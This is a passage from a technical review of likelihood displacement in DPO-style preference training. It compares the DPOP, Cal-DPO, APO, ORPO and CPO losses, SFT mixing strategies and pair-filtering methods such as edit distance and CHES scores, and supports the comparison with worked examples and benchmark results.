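where λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. As long as the preferred response is at or above its reference log-probability, the fall is zero and DPOP is identical to DPO. According to Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, the motivation was that DPO can lose accuracy on pairs with a small edit distance, meaning that few changes turn one response into the other. The abbreviation has since acquired another meaning. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026)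 uses "DPOP" for a different loss, which penalises a third, generated response.

With λ = 5 and β still at 0.1, the penalty in outcome A of the two-outcome example is 50, because the preferred response has fallen by 10. This exceeds the margin of 30, and the loss is −log σ(−2), or about 2.13. In outcome B the preferred response has not fallen, so the loss stays at 0.049. The reference model's loss is 0.693, so the loss in outcome A is now about three times what it was before training.

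When the preferred response is below its reference level, the bracket equals its log-ratio multiplied by 1 + λ, minus the rejected response's log-ratio, so each unit the preferred response loses counts 1 + λ times. The loss is lower than the reference model's only if the rejected response has fallen more than 1 + λ times as far. In outcome A it has fallen four times as far, so any λ above 3 gives that outcome a higher loss than no training. *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues set λ to whole numbers from 5 to 500. At 500, a fall of 0.06 units would cancel a margin of 30, which makes the penalty nearly a hard floor at the reference level.

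The gradient condition changes in the same way. Below the reference level, a training step moves the parameters in proportion to (1 + λ) × g_w − g_l, which gives

change in log π(y_w) ∝ (1 + λ) × ‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩

change in log π(y_l) ∝ (1 + λ) × ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − ‖g_l‖²

The preferred response recovers if ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is smaller than (1 + λ) × ‖g_w‖². In the earlier example, where ‖g_w‖² was 4 and the inner product was 5, a λ of 5 raises the limit from 4 to 24, whereas a likelihood term with a weight of 0.005 raised it only to 4.4 at the start of training. The upward push on the preferred response also grows as the response falls further, because the penalty lowers the value inside the sigmoid and so increases the weight on the step. In outcome A, this push is about 110 times what it would be under DPO.

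The second formula shows that a corrective step can shrink the margin. In the example, it raises the preferred response by 19 units (times the step size and weight) but the rejected response by 21. Training would alternate between ordinary DPO steps, which lower the preferred response by 1 and the rejected response by 4, and occasional corrective steps. If the gradients stayed constant and the steps were small, about one step in 20 would be corrective, the preferred response would stay near its reference level, and the margin would grow about 8 per cent more slowly than under DPO.

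In this idealised case, any λ above 0.25 gives the same average result, since a larger λ makes the corrections bigger but rarer. Real steps aren't infinitely small, and with λ at 500, one corrective step would move the preferred response about 2,000 times as far as a DPO step does, unless the optimiser rescales or clips the gradient. So λ and the step size probably need tuning together, and Hu and colleagues count the extra setting as a drawback.

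Cho and colleagues object that DPOP doesn't remove the problem, because the loss still reaches its minimum when the rejected response's probability goes to zero, as long as the preferred response's probability is above zero. They are right about the minimum. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected one's by 120, the DPOP loss with λ = 5 is about 0.002, lower than outcome B's. Their loss map for DPOP is less persuasive. The penalty on that map becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability approaches zero, but whole responses routinely lose ten or more units of log-probability, and halving a probability takes off only 0.69.

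A more practical gap is that DPOP's penalty doesn't control where the probability goes. In the one-token example where "Yes" rose to 0.49, the preferred token "No" had lost no probability, so the penalty is zero and, unlike a likelihood term, does nothing to reverse the shift. Cho and colleagues also ran a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each, two of which never appeared in the training data, and report that DPOP, like DPO, can make such unseen responses more likely.

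### Cal-DPO

DPOP sets a floor and leaves everything above it to DPO. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each response a target instead, and penalise the squared distance from it:

Cal-DPO loss = −log σ(margin) + (log-ratio of preferred response − 1/(2β))² + (log-ratio of rejected response + 1/(2β))²

The first term is the DPO loss without β, which here serves only to set the targets.

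The targets come from the reward formula in the derivation of DPO. Xiao and colleagues drop its prompt term and require each log-ratio to equal the reward divided by β. They assign a reward of 1/2 to every preferred response and −1/2 to every rejected one, because preference pairs contain no rewards. Both choices are assumptions, since the prompt term doesn't cancel in the squared errors and the assigned rewards are the same for a near-tie as for a clear win.

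| | Reference model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-DPO loss with β = 0.1 | 50.7 | 1,450 | 650 |
| Cal-DPO loss with β = 0.001 | 500,001 | 471,700 | 470,900 |

With β at 0.1, the loss is close to zero when the preferred response has gained 5 units and the rejected one has lost 5. Both outcomes have a higher loss than the reference model, because their margin of 30 overshoots the intended 10. But Xiao and colleagues typically set β to 0.001 in their experiments, which moves the targets to +500 and −500. Both outcomes then have a lower loss than the reference model.

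Multiplying out the two squares explains the difference. Their total equals the sum of the squared log-ratios, minus the margin divided by β, plus a constant. The sum of the squared log-ratios differs by 800 between outcomes A and B whatever β is. A margin of 30, however, lowers the loss by 300 when β is 0.1 and by 30,000 when β is 0.001. At the smaller β, displacement therefore adds little to the loss compared with what the accompanying margin can subtract. The upper target is also out of reach at that β, since a response with a log-probability of −50 can gain at most 50 units. The squared error for the preferred response therefore always pushes its probability up, much like a likelihood term.

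At the first step, Cal-DPO requires the same gradient condition as DPO. Both log-ratios start at zero, equally far from their targets, so the step has the same direction as DPO's, g_w − g_l. The condition relaxes later, as the rejected response nears its target and the push on it weakens. With the constant gradients of the earlier example, the preferred response would fall by about 0.1 units before recovering if β were 0.1, but by about 13 if β were 0.001. In Cal-DPO's experiments on UltraFeedback and a dataset of Reddit summaries, the average log-ratio of preferred responses kept rising and stayed positive, while under DPO it fell below zero. Either the real gradients were less adverse than those in the example or training on other pairs helped.

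Xiao and colleagues also give two theorems about an idealised version of the loss that averages over samples from the reference model and uses the true reward. According to the first, the preference term has the same minimum as a likelihood loss weighted towards high-reward responses, but also pushes down responses that are more likely than their reward justifies. According to the second, the full loss is, up to a factor of β, an upper bound on the KL divergence of the trained model from the best possible one, so minimising it approximates reinforcement learning from human feedback.

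The second theorem does not hold in general. Suppose that two responses have equal reward, so that the best model is the reference model, and that the reference model gives one of them a probability of one in a million. If training raises that probability to 0.1, the KL divergence is about 1.06, but the idealised Cal-DPO loss is only about 0.12. The proof replaces a plain sum over responses with an average weighted by the reference model. This average gives almost no weight to responses that were rare under the reference model, and displacement can move probability onto such responses.

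The experimental results are more encouraging. Xiao and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback and compared Cal-DPO with several other losses, including SLiC and CPO. SLiC is a margin-based loss that stops widening the margin once it is large enough, and CPO adds a likelihood term to a preference loss. Scores are percentages.

| | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
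| Before preference training | 28.13 | 2.04 | 3.21 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 1.36 | 10.49 | 61.26 |
| SLiC | 33.74 | 1.38 | 12.45 | 55.38 |
| CPO | 33.06 | 2.15 | 13.32 | 57.00 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 2.42 | 21.72 | 63.23 |

DPO made the model worse at grade-school maths (GSM8K) and Cal-DPO made it better, which fits the idea that displacement harms tasks with one right answer. But SLiC, which has no target for either response, came within about a point of Cal-DPO, so preventing displacement can't be the whole explanation. The gain on IFEval is much larger, though all the scores there are low.

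Xiao and colleagues also trained smaller Pythia models on summarisation and dialogue, with GPT-4 as judge. Cal-DPO's win rate, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model's answers and with the dataset's preferred responses, was 67.5 per cent on summaries and 69.1 on dialogue, against 64.4 and 64.3 for DPO. DPOP was slightly better than DPO on summaries (65.9) and slightly worse on dialogue (63.3). In one sample answer, the DPO model replied to an unsafe request by repeating that it was "not a good match", which resembles the loops that Ren and Sutherland suspect the squeezing effect causes. The Cal-DPO model gave a short, coherent reply. These are selected examples, so they don't measure the difference between the models.

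The Cal-DPO paper describes the method as one extra line of code with no additional hyperparameters. This is true of the formula, but the paper reports a search over five values of β between 0.001 and 0.1, in which large values gave poor results. The experiments used only fixed datasets, not fresh samples from the model being trained.

### Anchored Preference Optimization

DPOP and Cal-DPO both assume that the preferred response should not become less likely. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) question this assumption in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. If a dataset's preferred responses deserve 8 out of 10 and the model's own answers usually deserve 9, making the preferred responses more likely can make the model worse. The worry is realistic because about 80 per cent of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback were written by models rated below Llama-3-8B-Instruct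 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard.

Anchored Preference Optimization (APO) therefore comes in two main versions. APO-zero is for preferred responses that are better than the model's own answers, and APO-down is for those that are worse:

APO-zero loss = −σ(β × log-ratio of preferred response) + σ(β × log-ratio of rejected response)

APO-down loss = σ(β × log-ratio of preferred response) − σ(β × margin)

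APO-zero favours raising the likelihood of the preferred response and lowering that of the rejected one, while APO-down favours lowering both, the rejected one further. The two losses therefore rank the outcomes in the two-outcome example in opposite orders. Loss values can be negative, and lower is better.

| | Reference model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| APO-zero loss | 0 | −0.251 | −0.453 |
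| APO-down loss | 0 | −0.684 | −0.453 |

APO-down is meant to cause displacement, so outcome A counts as success. However, its loss gives no more control than DPO's over which responses gain the lost probability.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues present the direction of each likelihood as explicit in the loss, and *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) repeats the description. It is accurate for each half of the update taken alone, but the two responses share parameters. The APO-zero step is proportional to

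δ(β × log-ratio of preferred response) × g_w − δ(β × log-ratio of rejected response) × g_l

where δ(t) = σ(t) × (1 − σ(t)), which is 0.25 at zero and shrinks towards zero on either side. Both log-ratios start at zero, so the first step again has the same direction as DPO's, and the preferred response falls if the gradient condition fails. As the rejected response drops, its δ shrinks and the condition relaxes. With β at 0.1 and the constant gradients used before, the preferred response would lose about 1.8 units before starting to recover.

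APO-zero's upward push on the preferred response is strongest at the reference level and fades as the response moves away in either direction, whereas DPOP pushes harder the further the response falls. Under APO-zero, a preferred response that has fallen by 50 units gets less than a thirtieth of the push it would get at the reference level. APO-zero should therefore handle a small early drop, but it is poorly suited to recovering a response that has already fallen a long way. The fading also has a benefit, since it limits how far training moves the model on any one pair.

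At the start of APO-down training, the upward and downward pushes on the preferred response cancel, so the loss pushes down only the rejected response. A response with a similar gradient falls too. Once the margin between the preferred and rejected responses has grown, the downward push on the preferred response outweighs the upward one.

To test the losses, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, called CLAIR, the rejected response is the model's own answer and the preferred response is GPT-4-turbo's light revision of it. In the second, a judge chooses between two of the model's answers, and in the third, it chooses between other models' answers. In the fourth, the preferred response is a new answer from GPT-4-turbo. They compared APO with DPO, KTO (another preference loss) and continued SFT on the preferred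 responses. An APO loss gave the best result on every dataset. APO on the CLAIR pairs did best overall, raising the model's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that correlates well with human rankings of models, by 7.65 per cent and closing 45 per cent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo.

According to the CLAIR paper's own analysis, most of the improvement came from the revised pairs rather than the loss. The two responses in a CLAIR pair shared 43 per cent of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 18 per cent when the answers came from other models. Yuan and colleagues argue that such overlap makes displacement more likely, yet these pairs were the most useful. A small difference between the responses makes it clearer what the model should learn, provided that the loss can handle such similar responses.

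### When the preferred response is a poor target

Suppose 80 per cent of a model's answers score 9 out of 10, 10 per cent are like the preferred response, and 10 per cent are like the rejected response and score 6. Training eliminates the answers like the rejected response, and any probability left over goes to the answers that score 9. The table shows the average score when answers like the preferred response score 8 and when they score 10.

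| Share of answers like the preferred response | Preferred kind worth 8 | Preferred kind worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (before training) | 8.60 | 8.80 |
| Falls to 2% | 8.98 | 9.02 |
| Stays at 10% | 8.90 | 9.10 |
| Rises to 50% | 8.50 | 9.50 |

DPOP is closest to the third row, where the share stays at 10 per cent. Its floor does little harm when the preferred responses are mediocre, but it prevents most of the possible gain when they are excellent. Cal-DPO and APO-zero are designed to produce the last row, which is the best result when the preferred responses are excellent but is worse than not training when they are mediocre. APO-down is designed to produce the second row. The example assumes that displaced probability goes to good answers. If it went to harmful ones, even a mediocre preferred response would be worth protecting.

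Choosing between APO's versions requires knowing whether the preferred responses are better or worse than the model's own, and the choice applies to the whole dataset. If 80 per cent of the preferred responses come from weaker models, APO-down suits most pairs but may lower the probability of good answers in the other 20 per cent. The right choice also changes as models improve, because responses that were better than one model's own can be worse than its successor's.

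The reference model is an equally imperfect standard. Its log-probability for a response measures how typical the response is of the model, not how good it is, so DPOP's floor is very low for an excellent answer in an unfamiliar style. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove a related limit for a broad family of losses that includes DPO. If training improves the model on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must also move the model away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model was ideal. This is because the margin is zero at the reference model and, for almost any set of preferences, moving the margin away from zero lowers the loss. The theorem doesn't cover the corrected losses, but similar reasoning applies because DPOP takes the same first step as DPO and Cal-DPO's targets are never zero.

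Cal-DPO's targets could in principle be finer-grained, since its derivation allows an actual reward in place of ±1/2, and UltraFeedback includes a GPT-4 score for every response. But a score alone would not determine whether a response's likelihood should rise or fall, because an answer that scores 8 is an improvement only for a model whose answers usually score lower. Determining this would also require scores for the model's own answers to the same prompts.

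## When, and on what text, should supervised fine-tuning be mixed in?

Adding a likelihood term on the preferred response to the DPO loss amounts to doing SFT in the same stage as DPO. An engineer can also run SFT before DPO. The SFT can use other text, which may be worthwhile if the preferred responses are mediocre.

### Before preference training or alongside it

SFT before DPO changes the model that preference training starts from, and that model usually becomes the reference model as well. Preferred responses therefore begin DPO with a higher log-probability, but nothing then stops it from falling. SFT alongside DPO leaves the reference model unchanged and keeps pushing that log-probability up until training ends.

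*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares the two approaches on preference pairs gathered for a different family of models. One model was trained with SFT on the preferred responses and then with DPO, using the SFT checkpoint as the reference. The other was trained on a preference loss with an SFT term weighted at 0.001. Running SFT first is meant to bring the model closer to unfamiliar responses before it has to tell good ones from bad. The mixed run had a turning point, which the paper attributes to an initial phase of sorting out formatting.

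However, SFT on the preferred responses before DPO doesn't protect them from displacement, and it may make displacement worse, as it did in Pang and colleagues' GSM8K runs. Ren and Sutherland found that response probabilities fell faster during DPO after a longer SFT phase. SFT at first also raises the probability of similar responses, including the rejected ones, but later lowers it as the preferred responses take up more of the probability. DPO then pushes down rejected responses that are already unlikely, which is when the squeezing effect is strongest.

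The gradient condition suggests a second reason. A response's gradient tends to shrink as its tokens become more likely, because the gradient with respect to each token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. Suppose the tokens of both responses start with a probability of about 0.5, and SFT raises the preferred response's tokens to 0.7 and the rejected response's to 0.55. The preferred gradient is then about two-thirds the length of the rejected one (0.3 against 0.45), so the preferred response's probability falls if the cosine between the two gradients is above 0.67. Before SFT the gradients were equally long, so it could not have fallen at any cosine.

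The strength of an SFT term used alongside DPO could also vary during training. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues examined when DPO's upward push on preferred responses and its downward push on rejected ones matter most. They took the final model's answers to held-out prompts and calculated, at earlier checkpoints, whether each push made those answers more likely. In Pythia-2.8B, trained on UltraFeedback, the upward push accounted for most of the increase in the answers' likelihood on prompts from the same dataset. On prompts from another dataset, it made the final answers more likely early in training and less likely later, while the downward push did the reverse.

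This might be a reason to fade out the SFT term, since a fixed SFT weight makes up a growing share of each update as DPO's weight falls. But the calculation shows only whether a push moves the model towards the answers it ended up giving, which may not be good. Wang and colleagues instead adjusted the downward push by stage, and report better results in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use.

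### SFT on both responses

Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. DPO then pushes down responses to which the model already assigns fairly high probability, so it should take less probability from responses outside the pair.

The reason is easiest to see for a single prediction. When a small step pushes down one token, the log-probability of any other token changes in proportion to

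its own probability + the rejected token's probability − the sum of all the squared probabilities

In the earlier example, the tokens had probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and pushing down the last one cut the middle token's probability by about half. For the middle token, the first two terms (its own probability and the rejected token's) add up to only 0.10, while the sum of squares is 0.82. If SFT first raises the rejected token to 0.34, leaving the others at 0.60 and 0.06, these values become 0.40 and 0.48, and the same large step cuts the middle token's probability by only a fifth. The top token still gains 0.22, but nearly all of that comes from the rejected token.

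Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the contrast in a toy classifier with 50 possible outputs, of which 5 to 11 are likely. When they lowered the probability of output 11, the most likely one, that probability moved to outputs 6, 9 and 10, and the rest barely changed. When they lowered the probability of output 42, which was about one in 100,000, output 11 became more likely and all the others became less likely, including 6, 9 and 10.

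They then tested the remedy on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. They ran SFT on only the preferred responses for one copy of the model, as in the ordinary pipeline, and on both preferred and rejected responses for another, then trained both copies with identical DPO. Adding the rejected responses to SFT raised their log-probability considerably but hardly affected that of the preferred responses. During DPO, the other responses they tracked lost probability more slowly in the second copy than in the first, and the summed log-probability of the model's most likely tokens ended lower. Both changes indicate weaker squeezing.

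GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku compared the quality of the two models' answers to 1,000 test prompts after two epochs of SFT and varying amounts of DPO. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each judge chose the model trained on both responses.

| Epochs of DPO | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 65.2 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 69.3 | 60.5 |
| 6 | 66.7 | 54.3 |

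Before DPO, the model was slightly worse than the baseline, as expected after training on rejected responses. After DPO it was ahead, but the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the 51.5% win rate from Claude's judgements is not clearly better than a draw. The comparison excluded answers that had degenerated into repetition, which were less common under the new method, so the true gain may be larger. But the new method also used twice as many SFT examples, and so made twice as many updates over two epochs. Ren and Sutherland report no control that replaced the rejected responses with extra good ones, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

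*MaPPO* later added an SFT step to counter squeezing, apparently this same one, to repeated rounds of DPO on fresh samples, with mixed results. Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user prompts.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, without | AlpacaEval 2, with | Arena-Hard, without | Arena-Hard, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 29.5 | 35.6 | 25.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 33.8 | 51.4 | 46.9 | 33.5 |
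| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 45.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 40.3 |

Both Qwen models ended below the Arena-Hard scores they had before any preference training (42.9 and 43.6). Perhaps the SFT step undid some of their earlier instruction tuning, and the Llama model had less to lose because it started lower (10.2). The comparison includes no log-probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the step weakened squeezing in any of the three models.

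The remedy also seems poorly suited to safety data. Ren and Sutherland's argument relies on both responses often being reasonably good. If the rejected response complies with an unsafe request, SFT on it would first train the model to comply, and DPO would then have to reverse that training.

Rejected responses sampled from the model are already likely, without any training on them. Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), presents SFT on both responses as an approximation to such sampling that makes fixed rejected responses more "on-policy", or closer to what the model would write itself. Fresh samples also help with the gradient condition. The gradient of the log-probability averages to exactly zero over a model's own samples, so the inner product of g_w and g_l is also zero on average. DPO's weight is about the same for every sample at the start of training, and while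 that holds, the average DPO step is an SFT step on the preferred response.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives a similar approximation and tests it on filtered versions of UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2. DPO with fixed preferred responses and freshly sampled rejected ones performed almost identically to continued SFT on the preferred responses alone. With such data, an extra SFT term would probably add little.

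### Preferred responses, other good responses or the model's own

Preferred responses are the obvious text for SFT because they are already in the dataset and are the ones whose likelihood may fall, but their quality limits what the model can learn from them. Good responses from experts or a stronger model avoid this limit. Liu and colleagues' derivation of the likelihood term permits such text because it works with any set of baseline responses. SLiC, the margin-based loss in Cal-DPO's comparison, likewise raises the likelihood of a separate reference response. However, training on separate text helps maintain the preferred response's likelihood only to the extent that the two are similar.

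The average NLL of the starting model's own answers is lowest when the model keeps its original distribution. SFT on these answers therefore has zero average gradient at first and pulls the model back as it drifts. This could protect abilities that the preference data don't cover. On the preference prompts, however, it works against DPO, because the model's own answers include those that DPO should remove.

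Before training, the example model assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "No", 0.40 to "Never" and 0.10 to "Yes". The table gives the average NLL of three kinds of text for two possible training outcomes. In both, the probability of "Never" falls to 0.01.

| Text for SFT | "No" 0.50, "Yes" 0.49 | "No" 0.98, "Yes" 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response ("No") | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Starting model's own answers | 2.26 | 2.31 |
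| Own answers without "Yes" | 2.43 | 2.06 |

Unfiltered answers slightly favour the outcome in which "Yes" takes over, because some of them were "Yes". Removing those reverses the ranking.

Rejection sampling is a practical form of this filter. The model answers each prompt several times, and only answers that pass a check go into the SFT data. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes a three-stage recipe whose second stage is rejection-sampling SFT and whose third is DPO. Qwen3-8B scored 31.0 per cent after the first stage and 42.8 after all three, but only 37.1 when DPO followed the first stage directly. The shorter route had 7 per cent fewer preference pairs, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gap. The much stronger Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.0 after the first stage, 78.8 when DPO followed directly and 79.6 after the full recipe.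 The extra SFT thus added 5.7 points to the small model, about half its total gain, but only 0.8 to the large one. These results don't show whether the extra SFT worked by reducing displacement, because imitating correct solutions could also improve the model directly.

### ORPO and CPO

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) each combine SFT and preference learning in one loss, without a reference model. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives the ORPO loss, which for one pair is

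ORPO loss = −log p(y_w) + λ × [−log σ(log odds(y_w) − log odds(y_l))]

odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y))

Here p(y) is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, so −log p(y_w) is the average NLL per token. The CPO loss, as *MaPPO* gives it, is

CPO loss = −log σ(β × [log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)]) + λ × [−log π(y_w)]

CPO's training step combines g_w and g_l in the same way as DPO with a likelihood term. Removing the reference model changes only the weight on the DPO part, which now depends on the raw gap between the two responses' log-probabilities. That gap is sensitive to length. If the preferred response has a log-probability of −200 because it is long and the rejected one has −50, the loss treats the pair as badly misranked even if the preferred response is more likely per token.

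The table applies both losses to the two-outcome example. For CPO, β is 0.1 and λ is 0.2, the values *MaPPO* used.

| | Reference model | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO with λ = 0.1 | 1.066 | 1.236 | 1.035 |
| CPO, NLL summed over tokens | 10.598 | 12.040 | 10.040 |
| CPO, NLL averaged over tokens | 0.798 | 0.280 | 0.240 |

Both losses are lower for outcome B than for outcome A. With ORPO and the summed form of CPO, the loss is also higher for outcome A than for no training. With the averaged form of CPO, a run could still drift towards outcome A while the loss falls, as it could with any small likelihood term.

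ORPO's SFT part dominates at first. At the reference model's probabilities, the upward push on the preferred response is about 14 times the downward push on the rejected one. With the gradients from the earlier example (‖g_w‖² = 4, ‖g_l‖² = 9, inner product 5), one step would raise the preferred response by 3.9 times the step size and the rejected one by 4.7 times the step size. ORPO is therefore good at preventing displacement, but on very similar pairs it may act mostly as SFT and make the rejected response more likely as well.

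*ORPO* (2024) justifies the odds ratio as a milder way to separate the responses than a plain probability ratio. In outcome A, the gap in average log-probability is 0.64, but the gap in log-odds is 0.83, so the loss becomes small before the rejected response's probability has fallen as far as it would with a probability ratio. According to the paper, a probability ratio would suppress the rejected response's tokens too strongly in a model that hasn't yet adapted to the domain through SFT. The difference between the two ratios shrinks for unlikely text, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when both are small.

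Leaving out the reference model saves the memory and computation that a second model needs. But neither loss then measures how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, so only the SFT term anchors it.

### What developers do in practice

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes repeated rounds of SFT followed by DPO, with an SFT term (NLL on the preferred responses, weighted 0.2) added to the DPO loss. Meta added this term to preserve formatting and to stop the log-probability of preferred responses from falling. It also excluded special formatting tokens from the DPO loss after finding that they could cause repetition or abrupt endings. Its explanation was that DPO pushes the likelihood of tokens shared by both responses up and down at once, which fits Yuan and colleagues' analysis of shared words.

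Of the later recipes, *Atla Selene Mini* kept its NLL term within the DPO stage, while the 2026 chemistry recipe used a separate stage for the extra SFT.

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) gives a reason to evaluate each stage separately. After SFT on curated data, a model won 51.3 per cent of comparisons with a baseline and lost 14.4 per cent. After SFT and then DPO, it won 45.8 per cent and lost 12.7 per cent, while the share of comparisons in which both answers failed rose from 14.4 to 18.8 per cent. A prompt-by-prompt comparison suggested that DPO had introduced some of these failures. Yet when assessors compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one with DPO more often. Average preference can evidently improve even as outright failures increase.

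### A test on tasks outside the preference data

An SFT term can keep the likelihood of preferred responses steady while other abilities deteriorate. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a length-normalised DPO loss (β = 0.5) and an SFT term, weighted 0.5, on the average NLL of the preferred responses. Training ran for 180 steps and changed only added parameters, equal to 0.034 per cent of the model. Yuan repeated the training with eight random seeds, six of them unseen when he fixed the analysis plan.

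The training set had 549 pairs about US company filings. In 378 of them, the preferred response was a detailed analysis and the rejected one a shortened version without numbers or dates. In the other 171, the preferred response called the right software tool and the rejected one called the wrong tool. Ye Yuan then tested performance on three tasks with 160 items each. Extraction required the company's ticker symbol, section and filing date. The JSON task required a tool call in a structured text format. Routing required classifying each query by type, using one of five fixed labels. Only the JSON task resembled any of the preference pairs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seeds.

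| Task | Before DPO | After | Change in points | 90% interval across seeds | Seeds within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | 0 of 8 |

The extraction task passed a test for a change of less than five points in either direction. The JSON task narrowly failed it because a second interval, calculated over test items, reached −5.31 points. Most of the JSON errors were wrong ticker symbols in otherwise valid calls.

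By the usual measure, the SFT term prevented likelihood displacement. The preferred responses' log-ratio ended at +0.05 per token, while the rejected responses' log-ratio fell to −14.2. That fall accounted for at least 96 per cent of the margin at every checkpoint. These figures come from the compressed 4-bit model that Ye Yuan trained. With the same added parameters on the uncompressed model, the margin was less than half as large, and the preferred log-ratio dipped to −0.17 before recovering to −0.03.

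Correct answers on the test tasks were less stable. On the uncompressed model, their log-probability fell by 0.15 per token for extraction, 1.04 for JSON and 1.47 for routing. A fall of 1.47 leaves a token with about 23 per cent of its original probability. The drop in likelihood doesn't explain the whole pattern, though, since JSON answers lost nearly as much as routing answers but remained mostly correct. The rigid structure of a JSON call may mean that the right token is still the most likely one even after its probability has fallen.

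Routing accuracy fell most sharply, from 81.6 to 58.7 per cent, as β times the margin grew from about 1 to 3. At the low point, almost 20 per cent of the outputs were not valid labels. Many were made-up labels in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Invalid labels later became less common, while the share of valid but wrong labels kept rising.

In the study, holding the preferred likelihood steady did not prevent damage on other tasks. There was no run without the SFT term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced that damage, had no effect or contributed to it. It could have contributed, because its weight was twice that of DPO's own push on the preferred response at the start of training, nearly four times when β times the margin reached 1, and 21 times at 3. Most of the upward push during the worst of the decline therefore came from SFT, largely on long analytical answers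 that look nothing like a routing label. The downward push on rejected responses could equally have caused the damage.

Three tasks are also too few to establish why routing got worse and extraction didn't. Extraction shared company names and filing sections with the training pairs, and its format also differed from routing's. The pairs were artificial and easy to separate, and Ye Yuan didn't test refusals. A run with the SFT weight set to zero would isolate the effect of the SFT term. That term used only the preferred responses, although the model's original SFT data contained routing labels. Adding those earlier examples back would test whether the choice of text caused the decline in routing.

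## Which preference pairs should be filtered out, and how are they found?

The remedies described so far keep the dataset and change the loss or the stages of training. Another option is to keep plain DPO and remove the preference pairs that cause most of the displacement. These are likely to be pairs whose two responses are similar, but similarity can be measured in wording, meaning or the model's internal representations, and different measures identify different pairs.

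### Edit distance

The simplest measure, edit distance, compares wording. It is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other. Dividing it by length, usually that of the longer response, gives the normalised edit distance, which runs from 0 for identical responses to 1 for responses that share no tokens. If each word counts as one token, "The answer is 12" and "The answer is 15" differ by one edit in four tokens, a normalised distance of 0.25.

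The edit distance between a pair's two responses can be calculated without a model, so filtering with it takes almost no compute. Pal and colleagues, who introduced DPOP, named small edit distances as a cause of displacement after observing the effect in controlled settings.

### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues compare hidden states instead. Write H_w for the sum of the hidden states at all positions in the preferred response and H_l for the sum over the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

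CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's log-probability. The formula has the same form as the gradient condition but uses summed hidden states instead of gradients.

Suppose a preferred response has two tokens, with hidden states (2, 1) and (1, 0). Then H_w is (3, 1) and ‖H_w‖² is 10. The table gives the score for three possible rejected responses. They all start with the same hidden state, because it depends only on the prompt.

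| Rejected response | Hidden states | H_l | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, two tokens | (2, 1), (2, 0) | (4, 1) | 3 | 0.75 |
| Different, two tokens | (2, 1), (−1, 1) | (1, 2) | −5 | −1.25 |
| Different, four tokens | (2, 1), (−1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) | (3, 4) | 3 | −0.875 |

CHES is an unusual similarity measure because two different responses can score higher than two identical ones. Identical responses score zero, while the pair in the first row scores 3. The score also depends on which response is preferred. Swapping the labels in the first row changes it from 3 to −4 but would not change the edit distance. The gradient condition is also asymmetric, since it compares the inner product only with the squared norm of the preferred response's gradient.

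To filter a dataset, an engineer runs the model once over every pair before training, scores each pair and removes those with the highest scores. This requires one forward pass per response and no gradients, so it uses much less compute than an epoch of training. The scores apply only to that model as it was before training, because its hidden states change as training proceeds.

### How the score follows from the theory

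The derivation starts from the output matrix, which holds the token vectors.

1. For a given response, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to this matrix is a sum over positions. Each position contributes its hidden state combined with a prediction error, which is 1 for the token that actually comes next, minus the model's predicted probabilities.
2. The inner product of two responses' gradients is therefore a sum over all pairs of positions, one from each response. Each term is the inner product of the two hidden states multiplied by a coefficient, which is the inner product of the two prediction errors.
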